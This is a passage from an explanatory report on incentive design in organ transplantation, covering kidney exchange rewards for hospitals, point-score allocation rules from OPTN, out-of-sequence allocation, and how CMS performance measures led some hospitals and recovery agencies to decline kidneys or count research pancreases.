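The rewards in this theorem maximise transplants minus costs as hospitals see them, so they achieve the best result for society only if hospitals weigh costs as society does. In practice, correct rewards would solve only part of the problem. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that wrong rewards prevent between 55 and 120 transplants a year, depending on how strongly hospitals respond to rewards, which they could not determine from their data. Even 120 is only half of their conservative estimate of the total loss. Agarwal, Ashlagi and colleagues (2019)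 show in their *Online Appendix* that an exchange usually produces too few transplants to compensate hospitals for their costs as well.

### The 2013 test of same-hospital points

The US national pilot tried a simpler incentive, a 75-point bonus for a match between a donor and a patient at the same hospital. The bonus was added so that a hospital enrolling pairs it could match itself would be more likely to keep those matches. Stewart and colleagues tested whether a larger bonus might attract more easy pairs. They reran 15 searches from May 2011 to May 2012 with the bonus set at 0, 75, 200 and 9,999,999 points. The largest bonus forces the software to choose same-hospital matches wherever it can.

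As the bonus rose, total matches fell from 200 to 182, while the share made within a single hospital rose from 4.5 to 19.2 per cent. Most of the additional same-hospital matches were in chains started by altruistic donors. The most sensitised patients (CPRA of 96 or more) fell from 14.5 to 11 per cent of matches, or from about 29 matches to 20.

These results show the downside of the bonus but cannot show its benefit. The old searches contain only pairs that hospitals enrolled under the old points, and Stewart and colleagues report that no hospital in that period entered pairs it could have matched itself. A larger bonus might have persuaded hospitals to enrol such pairs, but repeating the old searches could not detect any resulting gain, however large, because those pairs were never in the pool.

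Agarwal and colleagues later estimated that an easy pair adds 1.34 transplants in the Registry's pool. At that rate, hospitals would have to submit 13 or 14 more easy pairs to the pilot to make up for 18 lost matches. But hospitals would otherwise have swapped these pairs internally, at one transplant each, so the national gain is only 0.34 per pair, and it would take about 53 pairs to keep the national total from falling. This calculation is rough, because the Registry's pool is larger than the pilot's and not every match leads to a transplant.

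Woodbury and Stewart report a later survey of transplant professionals in which 57 per cent of respondents said the pilot's incentives for enrolling internally matchable pairs were insufficient. The committee then proposed raising the same-hospital points. Ashlagi and Roth doubt that such points can solve the problem. The points do not guarantee a hospital the swaps it could arrange itself, and if they do keep a swap inside the hospital, an easy pair may still be wasted.

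### Lotteries, credits and points

Ashlagi and Roth propose a lottery that favours hospitals which enrol easy pairs. Suppose a hospital has one A–O pair and two O–A pairs, and could match the A–O pair with either O–A pair. The rest of the pool has two A–O pairs and four O–A pairs. If the hospital hides its A–O pair, the exchange draws two of the six O–A pairs at random. The hospital can then match the hidden pair with one of its own O–A pairs, if either missed out, and expects 2.53 transplants in all.

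If the hospital enrols the A–O pair, the lottery guarantees a match for one of its O–A pairs. The hospital still keeps two tickets in the draw for the remaining places, and its other O–A pair gets a place if either ticket wins. Its expected number of transplants is now 2.60. Ashlagi and Roth prove that, with this kind of lottery, enrolling every pair is close to each hospital's best strategy in large pools if the other hospitals do the same.

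However, the incentive in this example is weak. The hospital gains 0.07 of a transplant by enrolling the A–O pair, which would not offset a burden equivalent to 0.2 of a transplant. The lottery also does not factor in future searches, although patients and donors arrive continually.

Hajaj, Dickerson and colleagues (2015), in *Strategy-Proof and Efficient Kidney Exchange Using a Credit Mechanism*, use repeated searches to reward honesty. Each hospital has a credit balance, and in each period the exchange changes it by

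4k × (pairs enrolled − k)

where *k* is the number of pairs the hospital receives in an average period. A hospital with a *k* of 5 loses 20 credits for each pair it hides. The software then finds the maximum number of transplants and uses the credits only to choose among plans that reach it. It takes the hospitals in random order. A hospital with a balance of zero or more gets the plan that serves the most of its patients, and one with a negative balance gets the plan that serves the fewest. The software then adjusts the balance by the difference between the two.

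Hajaj and colleagues prove that hospitals do not benefit in the long run from hiding pairs, but they assume that a pair can be matched only in the period when it arrives and that the exchange knows each hospital's *k*. An honest hospital loses credits whenever it receives fewer patients than usual. The formula also counts every pair equally, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, so a hospital earns as much credit for an O–A pair as for an A–O pair.

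Agarwal and colleagues suggest a points system based on their theorem. A hospital would earn points when the exchange matches one of its submissions and spend one point for each transplant its own patients receive. Points would not be awarded at enrolment because hospitals might then submit pairs just to collect points. Since some submissions never find a match, the award must equal the additional transplants a submission produces divided by its chance of a match. For an easy pair, that is 1.34 ÷ 0.80, or about 1.68 points, which leaves the hospital 0.68 points ahead after its patient's transplant. For a hard pair, the award is 0.05 ÷ 0.36, or about 0.14 points, which leaves the hospital 0.86 points behind.

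Agarwal and colleagues compare these points with Feeding America's shares, but food banks receive shares according to need, whereas hospitals would earn points according to how useful their donors are. The exchange would reward hospitals through its choice of which of the many hard pairs to match, so an O–A patient could wait longer because their hospital had contributed few easy pairs. They say that any such scheme must also be fair and ethically acceptable, and report that the exchanges they consulted found the idea acceptable.

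### Mandates and payment

The United Kingdom, the Netherlands and Canada require participation in a single national programme. Agarwal and colleagues find little reason for the United States to do the same. Two exchanges, each twice the Registry's size, would produce 0.547 transplants per donor, compared with 0.555 for a single exchange four times its size. Competition between exchanges might also encourage new ideas.

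A mandate could backfire if the government banned internal swaps but could not force hospitals to enrol their pairs. Suppose a hospital can match 30 per cent of its pairs itself, the exchange can match 50 per cent, and the hospital values a transplant at $50,000. The effect of the ban depends on what it costs the hospital to enrol a pair:

- Below $10,000, the hospital enrols its pairs with or without the ban.
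- Between $10,000 and $25,000, the ban makes it enrol them, and the share matched rises from 30 to 50 per cent.
- Above $25,000, the hospital gives up exchange altogether, and the share falls from 30 per cent to zero.

Hospitals might also recruit fewer pairs, or report internal swaps as ordinary donations. Ashlagi and Roth add that laws on how hospitals treat patients are difficult to pass, because doctors need discretion in individual cases.

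Agarwal and colleagues therefore recommend that Medicare, the public insurer that covers most US patients with kidney failure, and private insurers subsidise the cost of using an exchange. Paying hospitals more for each transplant would also help. In their model, a $10,000 enrolment cost equals a fifth of the value of a transplant worth $50,000 to the hospital, but only a tenth if the transplant is worth $100,000. But the hospital would earn the same higher amount from an internal swap, so it would still have a reason to keep easy pairs for its own patients. CMS (2026), the agency in charge of Medicare, is running a mandatory payment model from July 2025 to June 2031 that adjusts Medicare payments to transplant hospitals using performance scores.

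### What US exchanges reward now

Neither the Registry nor the national pilot's table of points appears to reward hospitals for the additional transplants their pairs make possible. Agarwal and colleagues note that after 2014 the Registry began experimenting with rewards for enrolling easy pairs and donors, but as far as they knew, it did not base those rewards on additional transplants.

The Registry does reward hospitals that bring in altruistic donors. When Agarwal and colleagues studied it, the Registry gave a hospital priority for the kidney at the end of a chain if the hospital had supplied more of these donors than it had received kidneys for its unpaired patients. The hospital that receives the kidney chooses which of its waiting patients gets it, according to Osbun (2021).

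Other rewards go directly to patients and donors. Some patients could take their own donor's kidney but join the National Kidney Registry to find one with a closer tissue match. The Registry's *Kidney Matching Tips* tells hospitals that about 95 per cent of these patients will find a well-matched donor within one to three months. The Registry also runs a voucher programme, which gives a patient priority for a future transplant in return for a donation. *Kidney Matching Tips* advises hospitals to enrol pairs in this programme where possible, because voucher holders have priority over patients in ordinary pairs.

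According to the National Kidney Registry's *Quarterly Report Q3 2024* (2024), transplants for patients with compatible donors rose from 13 in 2015 to 191 in 2023, and reached an annual rate of 247 in 2024. These pairs resemble the easy pairs that hospitals tend to withhold, and they could have proceeded with a transplant without any exchange. Their growing number suggests that an exchange can attract easy pairs by offering the patients in those pairs something better, without keeping accounts for hospitals.

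The Registry also reimburses donors for travel and lost wages. *Strategic Innovations to Reduce Disincentives and Increase Living Kidney Donation* (Leonberg-Yoo, Redfield and colleagues, 2025) reports that 51 per cent of donors received such payments. Only donors who give through the Registry qualify, which may encourage hospitals to use it, but the payments do not cover the hospitals' own costs. The Alliance for Paired Kidney Donation (APKD) competes for hospitals more directly by advertising "no-penalty", lower-cost terms.

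It is uncertain whether withholding has fallen. The Registry arranged 33 per cent of US exchange transplants in 2014. Its 2024 report compares outcomes for 4,161 exchange transplants it had arranged since 2008 with 6,208 arranged without it. Subtracting Agarwal and colleagues' counts for 2008 to 2014 suggests that the Registry's share after 2014 was about half, although the two datasets may not cover exactly the same transplants. Hospitals may be withholding fewer pairs, but the share would also have risen if more hospitals had joined while still keeping their easiest pairs, or if compatible pairs accounted for much of the growth. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need a list of every pair each hospital could have enrolled, including those it matched itself.

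## Point scores for organs from deceased donors in the United States

National rules determine which patient is offered each organ from a deceased donor first. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), whose members include the transplant hospitals, writes these rules. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees the network. About 100,000 people are waiting for an organ at any time, most of them for a kidney, and US hospitals performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025, according to ABC News' *How the US organ transplant system works and what to ask* (2026).

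A regional organ recovery agency enters each organ's details into a computer system, which produces a ranked list of possible recipients. The agency offers the organ to the first patient's hospital, which must quickly accept or refuse. If the hospital refuses, the agency makes the offer for the next patient on the list. Organs deteriorate during this process. *Arizona woman's 3-year wait for an intestine* (Neergaard, 2026) reports that about one donated organ in five goes unused, usually because nobody found a recipient in time.

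### The 2018 heart rules

The older rules sort patients into classes and place everyone in a higher class ahead of everyone in a lower one, however small the difference between them. Donor hearts are still allocated this way. In 2018 OPTN replaced three classes with six, meant to track urgency more closely, but a patient's class depends partly on the device supporting the heart. A patient with a balloon pump, a temporary device placed in the aorta, is in the second class, while a patient with a durable implanted pump is in the fourth, a lower priority than before the change.

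Anagnostides, Zilberstein and colleagues (2026) report in *Machine Learning for Heart Transplant Allocation Policy Optimization Should Account for Incentives* that, after the change, the share of patients whom doctors supported with a balloon pump until transplant rose from 7.0 to 24.9 per cent. They call this the "device game" and consider it manipulation. The balloon pump can cause bleeding and reduce the blood supply to other organs, so a doctor who chooses it to raise the patient's priority exposes the patient to risk without a medical reason. Many hospitals have since switched to a newer temporary pump, but the incentive remains.

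Anagnostides and colleagues also give the opposing view that the classes measure urgency only roughly, and an experienced doctor may see a danger that the criteria miss. Choosing the device that brings higher priority would then compensate for a bad rule.

The rise in balloon pumps is good evidence that the rule changed treatment, because patients' hearts did not suddenly change that much, but it does not show why doctors responded. Some may have given pumps to patients who did not need them. Others may have chosen a temporary pump because an implanted one now meant a longer wait, which could be right for that patient. If every hospital does the same, however, the extra priority cancels out and more patients are exposed to the risks of a temporary pump. Doctors can also ask a review board for an exception that raises a patient's class, so device counts measure only part of the response.

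OPTN already requires doctors to provide physical measurements that justify the use of a device. Anagnostides and colleagues want random audits, with penalties for devices that doctors cannot justify. They also want the ranking to rely less on anything a hospital can change.

Patients in the same class can also differ greatly. Among patients in the most urgent heart class who died waiting between 2010 and 2024, a quarter died within 13 days and a quarter survived for more than 118 days. Within a class, patients who have waited longer have an advantage. This helps stable patients whose hospitals registered them early, but does little for those who deteriorate within a week.

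### From classes to a composite score

OPTN plans to replace the classes for every organ with a composite score, under a framework it calls continuous distribution. The score has three ingredients. An *attribute* is a fact about the patient, often in relation to the donor, such as time waited or distance from the donor's hospital. A *rating scale* converts that fact into a percentage. A *weight* sets the number of points that a rating of 100 per cent earns. The score is then

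score = (weight₁ × rating₁) + (weight₂ × rating₂) + … + (weightₙ × ratingₙ)

The patient with the highest score gets the first offer. A device that slightly improves one rating would add a few points rather than move the patient above a whole class of other patients. Doctors could still gain by changing the rating, but they would gain less.

*Update on the Continuous Distribution of Kidneys, Winter 2025* (Temple, 2025) lists four candidate sets of weights for kidneys. Suppose a kidney could go to either of two adults. Ann has waited four years at a hospital 50 nautical miles from the donor. Ben has waited nine years at a hospital 500 miles away, but is a closer tissue match, with one mismatch at the most important site compared with Ann's two. They are otherwise alike. The table compares the two sets that differ most, A2 and D2, on a 100-point scale.

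| Attribute | Ann's rating | Ben's rating | A2: Ann and Ben | D2: Ann and Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time waited | 40% | 90% | 1.56 and 3.51 | 2.04 and 4.59 |
| Distance | 100% | 25% | 7.90 and 1.98 | 5.90 and 1.48 |
| Tissue match | 0% | 70% | 0 and 0.70 | 0 and 2.10 |
| Total | | | 9.46 and 6.19 | 7.94 and 8.17 |

Ann gets the kidney under A2 and Ben gets it under D2. Under A2, a patient who is 500 miles away instead of 50 loses as many points as 15 years of waiting would add. Under D2, the loss equals just under nine years of waiting.

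How much a factor adds to a patient's score depends on its rating scale as well as its weight. Sensitisation has a weight of 40 points in all four sets, ten times that of waiting time in A2. But its rating stays low until antibodies rule out about 99.9 per cent of donors and then climbs steeply, so it adds little to most patients' scores. The rating for waiting time reaches 100 per cent after ten years and keeps rising, so a patient who has waited 20 years gets double the nominal maximum score for it.

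### How committees chose the weights

OPTN first asked surgeons, patients, donor families and administrators what mattered to them, using the analytic hierarchy process. Participants compare attributes two at a time and say how much more important one is than the other. If someone rates urgency twice as important as survival after the transplant, and survival three times as important as distance, the weights are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. Real answers are rarely so consistent, so the method finds a compromise between them. OPTN ran the exercise for kidneys in autumn 2021 and added focus groups of patients and recovery agencies.

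Anagnostides and colleagues object to this method on several grounds. People with a stake in the result can skew their answers. For example, staff at a small rural hospital might favour wider sharing of organs because it would bring them more. Participants must also compare attributes with "all else being equal", although many medical factors occur together. They also have to judge weights, although they care about the effect of the whole policy. In one recent heart survey, being a past living donor received a weight of 13.9 per cent. This looks hard to defend on medical grounds for a fixed group of patients, but it could encourage donations and so increase the supply of organs.

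The kidney committee had a related problem. It used the public's answers to set initial weights and asked the Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients (SRTR), which analyses transplant data for the government, to simulate the results. In every version simulated, the most sensitised patients got fewer transplants than under the existing classes.

Working with researchers at MIT, the committee then reversed the procedure: it specified the outcomes it wanted, and software searched for weights that would produce them. The software was to minimise deaths on the waiting list, kidney failures within a year, and differences in transplant rates by blood group, region, race and sex. Children, the most sensitised patients and those with blood group B had to receive at least as many transplants as before.

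The four sets of weights differ because the committee varied two of the limits. A2 allows no increase in the median distance that kidneys travel, while D2 allows a 25 per cent increase. D2 also lets transplants fall by 3 per cent among the patients with the longest expected survival. The choice between Ann and Ben therefore depends largely on how much extra travel the committee will accept.

This is close to the approach that Anagnostides and colleagues recommend, in which people are asked about ends and computation finds the means. Choosing the limits still requires value judgements. Most of the limits are also set relative to the existing policy, so the new objective keeps many of the old one's priorities without anyone having to justify them again.

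### The blood group correction for lungs

Lungs were the first organ to move to a composite score, on 9 March 2023. *Impact of the Composite Allocation Score on Lung Transplant Waitlist* uses that date to divide patients into two eras. Monitoring soon showed that patients with blood group O were at a disadvantage, which the advance simulations had not predicted. Like group O patients waiting for kidneys, they depend on group O donors, whose organs can also go to patients in other groups. The old rules gave preference to patients of the donor's own blood group. The score replaced this preference with a few points, which other patients could easily outweigh.

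OPTN raised the points for blood group in September 2023, about six months after the launch. The fix was simple because OPTN only had to change some numbers in the formula. But OPTN needed data on actual transplants, broken down by blood group, to see that a fix was necessary.

### Organs that bypass the list

A score has no effect if the recovery agency ignores the ranked list based on it. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)* defines this practice as offering, accepting or transplanting an organ in a way that departs from the list and is inconsistent with policy. For example, if many hospitals have refused a kidney, the agency may call a hospital known to accept such kidneys and let it choose a patient.

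Anagnostides and colleagues report that the share of kidneys allocated out of sequence rose from 2 per cent in 2020 to 18 per cent in 2023. *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that agencies skipped waiting patients for 19 per cent of all transplants from deceased donors in 2024. One likely cause of the increase is that federal officials had begun to monitor each agency more closely for wasted organs.

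Defenders of the practice argue that an organ can become unusable during hundreds of refusals, even though somebody would gladly have taken it. Patients near the top of a kidney list have often waited for years and can expect a better offer soon, so their doctors have reason to refuse a poor kidney. A patient further down may prefer that kidney to more dialysis.

Critics answer that the skipped patients lose organs the rules had assigned to them, often without knowing it. Anagnostides and colleagues cite findings that bypassing tends to favour more affluent patients, and warn that close relationships between agencies and hospitals could lead to collusion. OPTN notes that the number of unused organs rose as bypassing increased. This is weak evidence that bypassing does not keep organs from going unused, because both would rise if agencies recovered more organs from older or sicker donors.

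Yu (2026), in *Is Expedited Kidney Donation More Effective Than In-Sequence?*, reports that 4,595 kidneys were allocated out of sequence in 2024. Over the study period, the median position at which agencies left the list fell from 393 to 28, which is too few places to show that nobody on the list wants the kidney. OPTN's kidney committee proposed 100 offers as one sign that a kidney is hard to place, and wanted other signs as well. Staff may sometimes be able to predict from the donor's age and health that a kidney will be hard to place, but those predictions need to be tested separately.

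The critics also have the stronger legal argument. Federal regulations let a transplant hospital redirect an organ that would otherwise go to waste, but the health department has advised OPTN that this provision does not authorise recovery agencies to offer organs out of sequence.

On 21 February 2025, the health secretary ordered OPTN to address out-of-sequence allocation, and in May HRSA (2025) asked for a definition precise enough to measure it. In a July memo, HRSA (2025) accepted that transplantation is the system's end goal but said that allocation must still be fair and follow the rules. A public dashboard opened in August and showed that 15.2 per cent of allocations in June had been out of sequence. By early 2026 the rate had fallen to 9 per cent, according to Anagnostides and colleagues.

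The speed of this fall suggests that agencies could have followed the list more often than they did. It is harder to say whether the fall left more organs unused, because Neergaard's October 2026 figure of one unused organ in five is too rough to show a small change in either direction.

OPTN has also been designing a lawful way to speed up the placement of kidneys at risk of going unused. In the draft that Temple describes, several hospitals would receive an offer at once and have 90 minutes to name up to three patients each. The kidney would go to the named patient who ranked highest on the original list. This resembles the simultaneous offers that researchers proposed for Feeding America's short-notice donations. Both proposals use a ranking to choose between competing claims.

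HRSA (2025) objected that nobody could audit the proposed policy, because the computer system does not reliably show how long an organ had been on ice when it was first offered out of sequence. By February 2026, the group working on out-of-sequence allocation had sent HRSA its draft proposals and was reviewing the response (OPTN, 2026). *Enhancing Accountability and Performance of the Organ Transplant System to Improve Outcomes*, a case study published in October by the American Institutes for Research, describes the wider reform as still under way.

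Bypassing can also corrupt the records. HRSA (2025) learned that a hospital sometimes accepts an organ for one patient and then gives it to a backup patient. The agency then usually changes the first patient's recorded "yes" to a "no". SRTR's simulations use past acceptances to predict which offers hospitals will take, so these changes could cause the simulations to treat acceptances as refusals.

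### More weight on distance for lungs

In October 2025, HRSA linked the growth of out-of-sequence lung allocation to the launch of the lung score. Wider sharing had made lungs more complicated to place, and giving nearby patients more points might make agencies less likely to depart from the list's order. But out-of-sequence allocation had also risen steeply for kidneys, which had no composite score, so the timing is poor evidence that the lung score caused the increase.

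OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* gives the weights before and after the resulting change:

| Part of the lung score | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expected survival without a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Expected survival after a transplant | 25 | 23.6 |
| Blood group, antibodies and height | 15 | 14.2 |
| Children and past living donors | 25 | 23.6 |
| Distance | 10 | 15 |

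Five points sound modest, but they alter the balance between distance and everything else considerably. Suppose a nearby patient's distance rating is 50 percentage points above a distant patient's. Under the old weights, the distant patient needed a lead of more than 5 points on the other attributes to come first. Now distance is worth 7.5 points, and every other point has shrunk by a eighteenth, so the same patient needs a lead of more than 7.9 old points, or 59 per cent more. (OPTN also changed the rating scale for distance, which this calculation leaves out.)

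The lung committee had little time to model the change. It found that weights on distance above 15 per cent were associated with more deaths on the waiting list (OPTN 2025, minutes of the Board meeting of 20 November). At 15 per cent, with a new rating scale, lungs travelled much shorter distances and most of the harm to children and patients with blood group O disappeared. Short patients, who need small lungs, remained vulnerable.

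All the committee's members were uncomfortable with any change, because out-of-sequence lung allocation had already fallen almost to its level before the score was introduced. They recommended 15 per cent only in case the Board decided it had to act immediately. Board members discussed whether the improvement would last once agencies no longer felt watched. The Board approved the change as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2.

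The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and 17 other patient groups protested that the Board had overridden its own experts without consulting the public, and warned that the change would lead to more deaths among hard-to-match patients. Some opponents overstated what those patients had lost. One public comment claimed that all five points had come from the biological attributes, but those attributes lost less than one point in total.

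The complaint about consultation is stronger. According to OPTN (2026), the change was still awaiting implementation in February 2026. It took effect only in May. The emergency measure took more than five months to start, which left time for public comment first. The change expires twelve months after taking effect unless the Board makes it permanent.

### Why the kidney score stalled

The kidney committee originally aimed to convert the classes into points with as little disruption as possible. In September 2023, when many kidneys were going unused and agencies were bypassing the list more often, the Board told the committee to reduce both problems and to consider a fast route for kidneys at risk of going unused.

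The committee considered several additions to the score. One would reverse the points for waiting time when a kidney is hard to place, a practice doctors call "dealing from the bottom of the deck". Patients who joined the list recently are often healthier and have more reason to accept such a kidney. Another would give points to patients whose hospitals have often accepted similar kidneys. The committee worried that this would keep sending kidneys to the same hospitals, much as Feeding America's offers favoured agencies that responded quickly.

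It also needed a simulator that could predict how many kidneys would go unused. SRTR tested nine versions. The best slightly underestimated the number, and none could reliably reproduce the time kidneys spend on ice. An optimiser that relies on such a simulator cannot be trusted to reduce that time, and delay is one of the main reasons kidneys go unused.

The committee had hoped to finish its proposal in 2025, but by July OPTN (2025) listed the project as paused. In November the Board was still discussing what the lung change implied for restarting work on other organs, and in spring 2026 OPTN reported that contractor changes and funding interruptions had slowed its work. Kidneys therefore almost certainly still go to patients by class in late 2026.

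### Why regions with many organs may resist sharing

Patients who can travel sometimes register at a second hospital where their chances are better. Katherine Screws of Phoenix waited three years for an intestine, then received one within weeks of joining the list at a hospital across the country. Only about 2 per cent of heart patients registered at more than one hospital between 2010 and 2024. Of these, 80 per cent received a transplant, compared with 73 per cent of the rest, though the two groups may have differed in other ways. Registering at a second hospital involves no deception, but it favours people who can afford the travel.

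Sharing organs more widely would reduce the need for such journeys, but it can also leave some regions worse off. *Dynamic Pooling and Regional Participation in Deceased-Donor Organ Allocation* (Okada, 2026) analyses this with a model in which patients and organs arrive at random. Patients leave the list if they wait too long, and an organ is lost if no compatible patient is waiting. A shared list can always do better than separate ones, because it allows every transplant the regions would have done alone and also makes use of organs that one region would have thrown away while a compatible patient waited in another.

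Okada's example has two regions. The first receives one organ for every two new patients, and the second receives one for every thirty. Patients gain either 1 or 2 units of benefit from a transplant. Half of the patients in the first region would gain 2 units, compared with five in six in the second. The table shows the average benefit per patient and the total for both regions. Its second row follows from Okada's formulas if ties between patients with equal benefit are broken at random.

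| Rule | First region | Second region | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate lists | 0.53 | 0.07 | 1.46 |
| Shared list, regions treated equally | 0.20 | 0.33 | 2.36 |
| Shared list, neither region worse off | 0.53 | 0.19 | 2.21 |
| Shared list, no group of patients worse off | 0.53 | 0.18 | 2.12 |

Equal treatment produces the largest total benefit, but the first region loses more than 60 per cent of its benefit. Even if its patients won every tie, it would lose about 14 per cent. Guaranteeing that neither region loses reduces the total by only about 6 per cent. A lottery at registration can do this by placing 46 per cent of the first region's low-benefit patients above the second region's high-benefit ones. The first region's low-benefit patients would still do worse than on a separate list, and protecting them as well reduces the total by a further 4 per cent.

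The model assumes a single type of organ that is equally likely to suit any patient, so these percentages are a poor guide to real regions. An American region also cannot leave the national system the way a hospital can keep a pair out of kidney exchange, but its hospitals can lobby for rules that keep organs nearby. Okada cites complaints about organs leaving the Midwest.

Okada's remedy would be difficult to adopt in the United States, because federal rules forbid allocating organs by where a patient lives or is registered, except to the extent that aims such as avoiding waste require it. That exception permits points for distance, which also keep more organs in the region that donated them. But nobody sets these points at the level that would leave each region no worse off than it would be on its own.

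## Performance measures for transplant hospitals and organ recovery agencies

OPTN's rankings help patients only if recovery agencies obtain organs and hospitals accept them. CMS, which runs Medicare, judges the agencies and hospitals by its own measures, and those that score poorly can lose their certification or money. Even a sound ranking can therefore fail if the people who carry it out risk more by scoring poorly than by ignoring the ranking's purpose.

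### First-year survival at transplant hospitals

Before 2007, OPTN monitored how many patients survived a kidney transplant, but it only twice recommended that the government withdraw a hospital's certification. CMS then introduced a stricter test, which Ng (2024), in *Performance Scores and Strategic Choices of Kidney Transplant Centers*, describes:

ratio = deaths observed within a year of transplant ÷ deaths expected

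Analysts used facts such as age, diabetes and the donor's cause of death to estimate each patient's risk of death. They added up these risks for all of a hospital's transplants over two and a half years to get its expected number of deaths. CMS flagged the hospital if the ratio of actual to expected deaths exceeded 1.5 and the probability of so high a ratio arising by chance was below 5 per cent. A second flag within 30 months put the hospital's certification and Medicare funding at risk.

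Deaths on the waiting list did not count, and hospitals did not have to tell patients about kidneys declined on their behalf. Suppose a hospital has had 5 deaths against 3.6 expected, and it receives an offer for a patient whose risk of dying within a year of the transplant is correctly estimated by the model at 10 per cent.

| Decision | What happens | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | The patient survives (90 per cent) | 5 ÷ 3.7 = 1.35 |
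| Accept | The patient dies (10 per cent) | 6 ÷ 3.7 = 1.62 |
| Decline | The patient survives or dies on dialysis | 5 ÷ 3.6 = 1.39 |

Accepting gives an average ratio of 1.38, slightly better than declining. But it carries a one in ten chance of crossing the threshold, so a risk-averse hospital may decline.

### Evidence that hospitals declined kidneys

Ng examined about 282,000 offers from 2003 to 2012, excluding 2007, and reconstructed each hospital's ratio on the day of each offer. Hospitals could also calculate their own ratios, because CMS published its model. Ng compared the change in acceptance after 2007 at hospitals with a ratio of 0.5 or more with the change at hospitals below 0.5, which had little reason to worry about the threshold.

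Ng found that acceptance fell by 6.1 percentage points, or 22 per cent of the average rate, at hospitals with a ratio between 1.4 and 1.5. It fell by 8.6 points when both patient and kidney were high-risk, and by 4.7 points when both were low-risk. Lloyd Ratner of Columbia Hospital told the New York Times in 2012 that "you can always find a reason to turn organs down."

Small hospitals reacted more strongly. With a ratio between 1.2 and 1.3, acceptance fell by 9.3 points at small hospitals and hardly at all at large ones. A single death raises a small hospital's ratio much more than a large one's. At a hospital with one expected death, a second death brings the ratio to 2, although two or more deaths would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. The requirement to rule out chance gave small hospitals some protection, but surgeons did not follow that part of the test closely because they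 lacked other hospitals' figures.

The exact size of the effect is uncertain. Acceptance fell by 3.3 points at hospitals just below the 1.4-to-1.5 group and by 1.9 points at those just above it, so the 6.1 figure may be partly noise. Most estimates for ratios between 0.7 and 1.5 are 3 to 5 points. The comparison also assumes that the 2007 rule did not affect hospitals with very low ratios. If they became more cautious too, the true effect is larger.

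Ng found little change in deaths among patients in the year after their first kidney offer, whether or not they received a transplant. The share of kidneys that went unused was also fairly stable. Ng suggests that declined kidneys went to patients further down the list, at hospitals less threatened by the measure, so the measure mainly changed who received them. This is plausible, but the mortality estimate is imprecise. For hospitals just below the threshold, it is compatible with anything from a 2-percentage-point fall in mortality to a 1-point rise. A year may also be too short to show the harm of staying on dialysis.

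### Recovery agencies and research pancreases

The United States has 55 organ recovery agencies, each responsible for one region. CMS used to judge them partly on figures they reported themselves and nobody verified. In December 2020 it adopted two new measures:

- donation rate = donors ÷ potential donors
- transplantation rate = organs transplanted ÷ potential donors

CMS estimates the number of potential donors by using death certificates to count people aged 75 or under who died in hospital of causes compatible with donation. An agency cannot easily alter this number, just as a food bank cannot alter the poverty figures behind its goal factor. CMS uses both a donation rate and a transplantation rate because an agency could do well on the transplantation rate alone by pursuing only young donors with many usable organs. The donation rate gives the agency a reason to also pursue an older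 donor with one usable kidney.

CMS compares each agency with the previous year's results, allowing a margin for chance. Agencies that reach the top-quarter mark on both rates keep their regions if they meet CMS's other requirements. Those that reach only the median must compete to keep theirs, and those below the median on either rate face decertification. CMS planned to first use these tiers for recertification in 2026.

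The rule's definition of a donor caused trouble. As CMS (2020) summarised it, a person counts as a donor even if the agency recovers only the pancreas, for research, and that pancreas also counts as a transplanted organ. CMS was following a 2004 law that requires it to count pancreases used for transplanting islet cells, which produce insulin, or for research on them. It expected little effect because this research was in decline.

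CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* (2026), a proposed rule from January, gives the number of pancreases that agencies reported recovering for research:

| 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 562 | 573 | 1,448 | 1,819 | 2,004 |

Clinical trials of islet cells did not grow to match. In October 2023, CMS found 16 active trials with room for at most 325 people.

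An agency with 1,000 potential donors and 370 transplanted organs has a transplantation rate of 37 per cent, below the median of 38.56 in CMS's 2025 report. By sending 16 pancreases to a laboratory, it could pass the median without a single extra transplant. (This leaves out CMS's adjustment for age and its margin for chance.)

In *Impact of CMS Final Rule on Organ Procurement Organization Metrics*, Miller, Wood and colleagues (2024) compared the 26 months before CMS published the rule with the 26 months after. Research pancreases rose from 1.7 to 5.1 per cent of the organs that counted as transplants, and at one agency they reached 20.3 per cent. Without them in the count, six of 57 agencies would have been in a different tier in 2021. Four would have dropped a tier, one of them to the lowest. The other two, which recovered few research pancreases, would have risen out of the lowest tier,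 because other agencies' research pancreases had raised the median they had to reach.

AOPO (2023), the agencies' association, says it warned CMS that counting research pancreases could skew comparisons, and that its members followed the rule as written. This is a fair defence of agencies that supplied real islet research, which Congress wanted to encourage, but recovering pancreases that no researcher needed would be gaming the measure. The figures strongly suggest that the rule caused the increase, but they do not show how many of the pancreases were useful.

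### How regulators responded

In January 2024, CMS (2024) noted the increase and told agencies that only pancreases used for islet cell research or transplantation counted. A letter to CMS from the U.S. Senate (2024) in June cited a bipartisan investigation and raised concerns that agencies were exploiting a loophole. In August, CMS acknowledged in *Organ Procurement Organization (OPO) Conditions for Coverage* (2024) that its reporting codes could not show whether a pancreas had gone to islet research. New codes arrived in October, so for most of 2024 CMS could not use the codes to check compliance, and the count kept rising.

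The January 2026 proposal would count research pancreases towards the donation rate but not the transplantation rate. This still satisfies the 2004 law, which does not require CMS to count them in every measure. Because an agency's tier depends on the worse of its two rates, research pancreases could no longer make up for a shortage of transplants. Agencies would also have to keep records proving that the research was genuine.

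The proposal leaves a smaller loophole. Donors who gave only a pancreas for research would still raise an agency's donation rate if the research qualified. In Miller and colleagues' data, such donors made up as many as 9 per cent of one agency's donors. CMS (2026) projected in March that it would issue the final rule late in the year. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reported in October that a Florida judge had cleared a new federal rule meant to remove poorly performing agencies.

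### Paying hospitals to transplant more kidneys

For kidney hospitals, CMS is now testing payments that reward transplants as well as survival, in the six-year Increasing Organ Transplant Access (IOTA) Model that began in July 2025. CMS chose regions at random and required the eligible hospitals in them to take part, 103 in all. Hospitals elsewhere serve as a comparison group. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Medicare is experimenting with how it pays for kidney transplants* sets out the scoring:

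| Part of the score | Points | How hospitals earn them |
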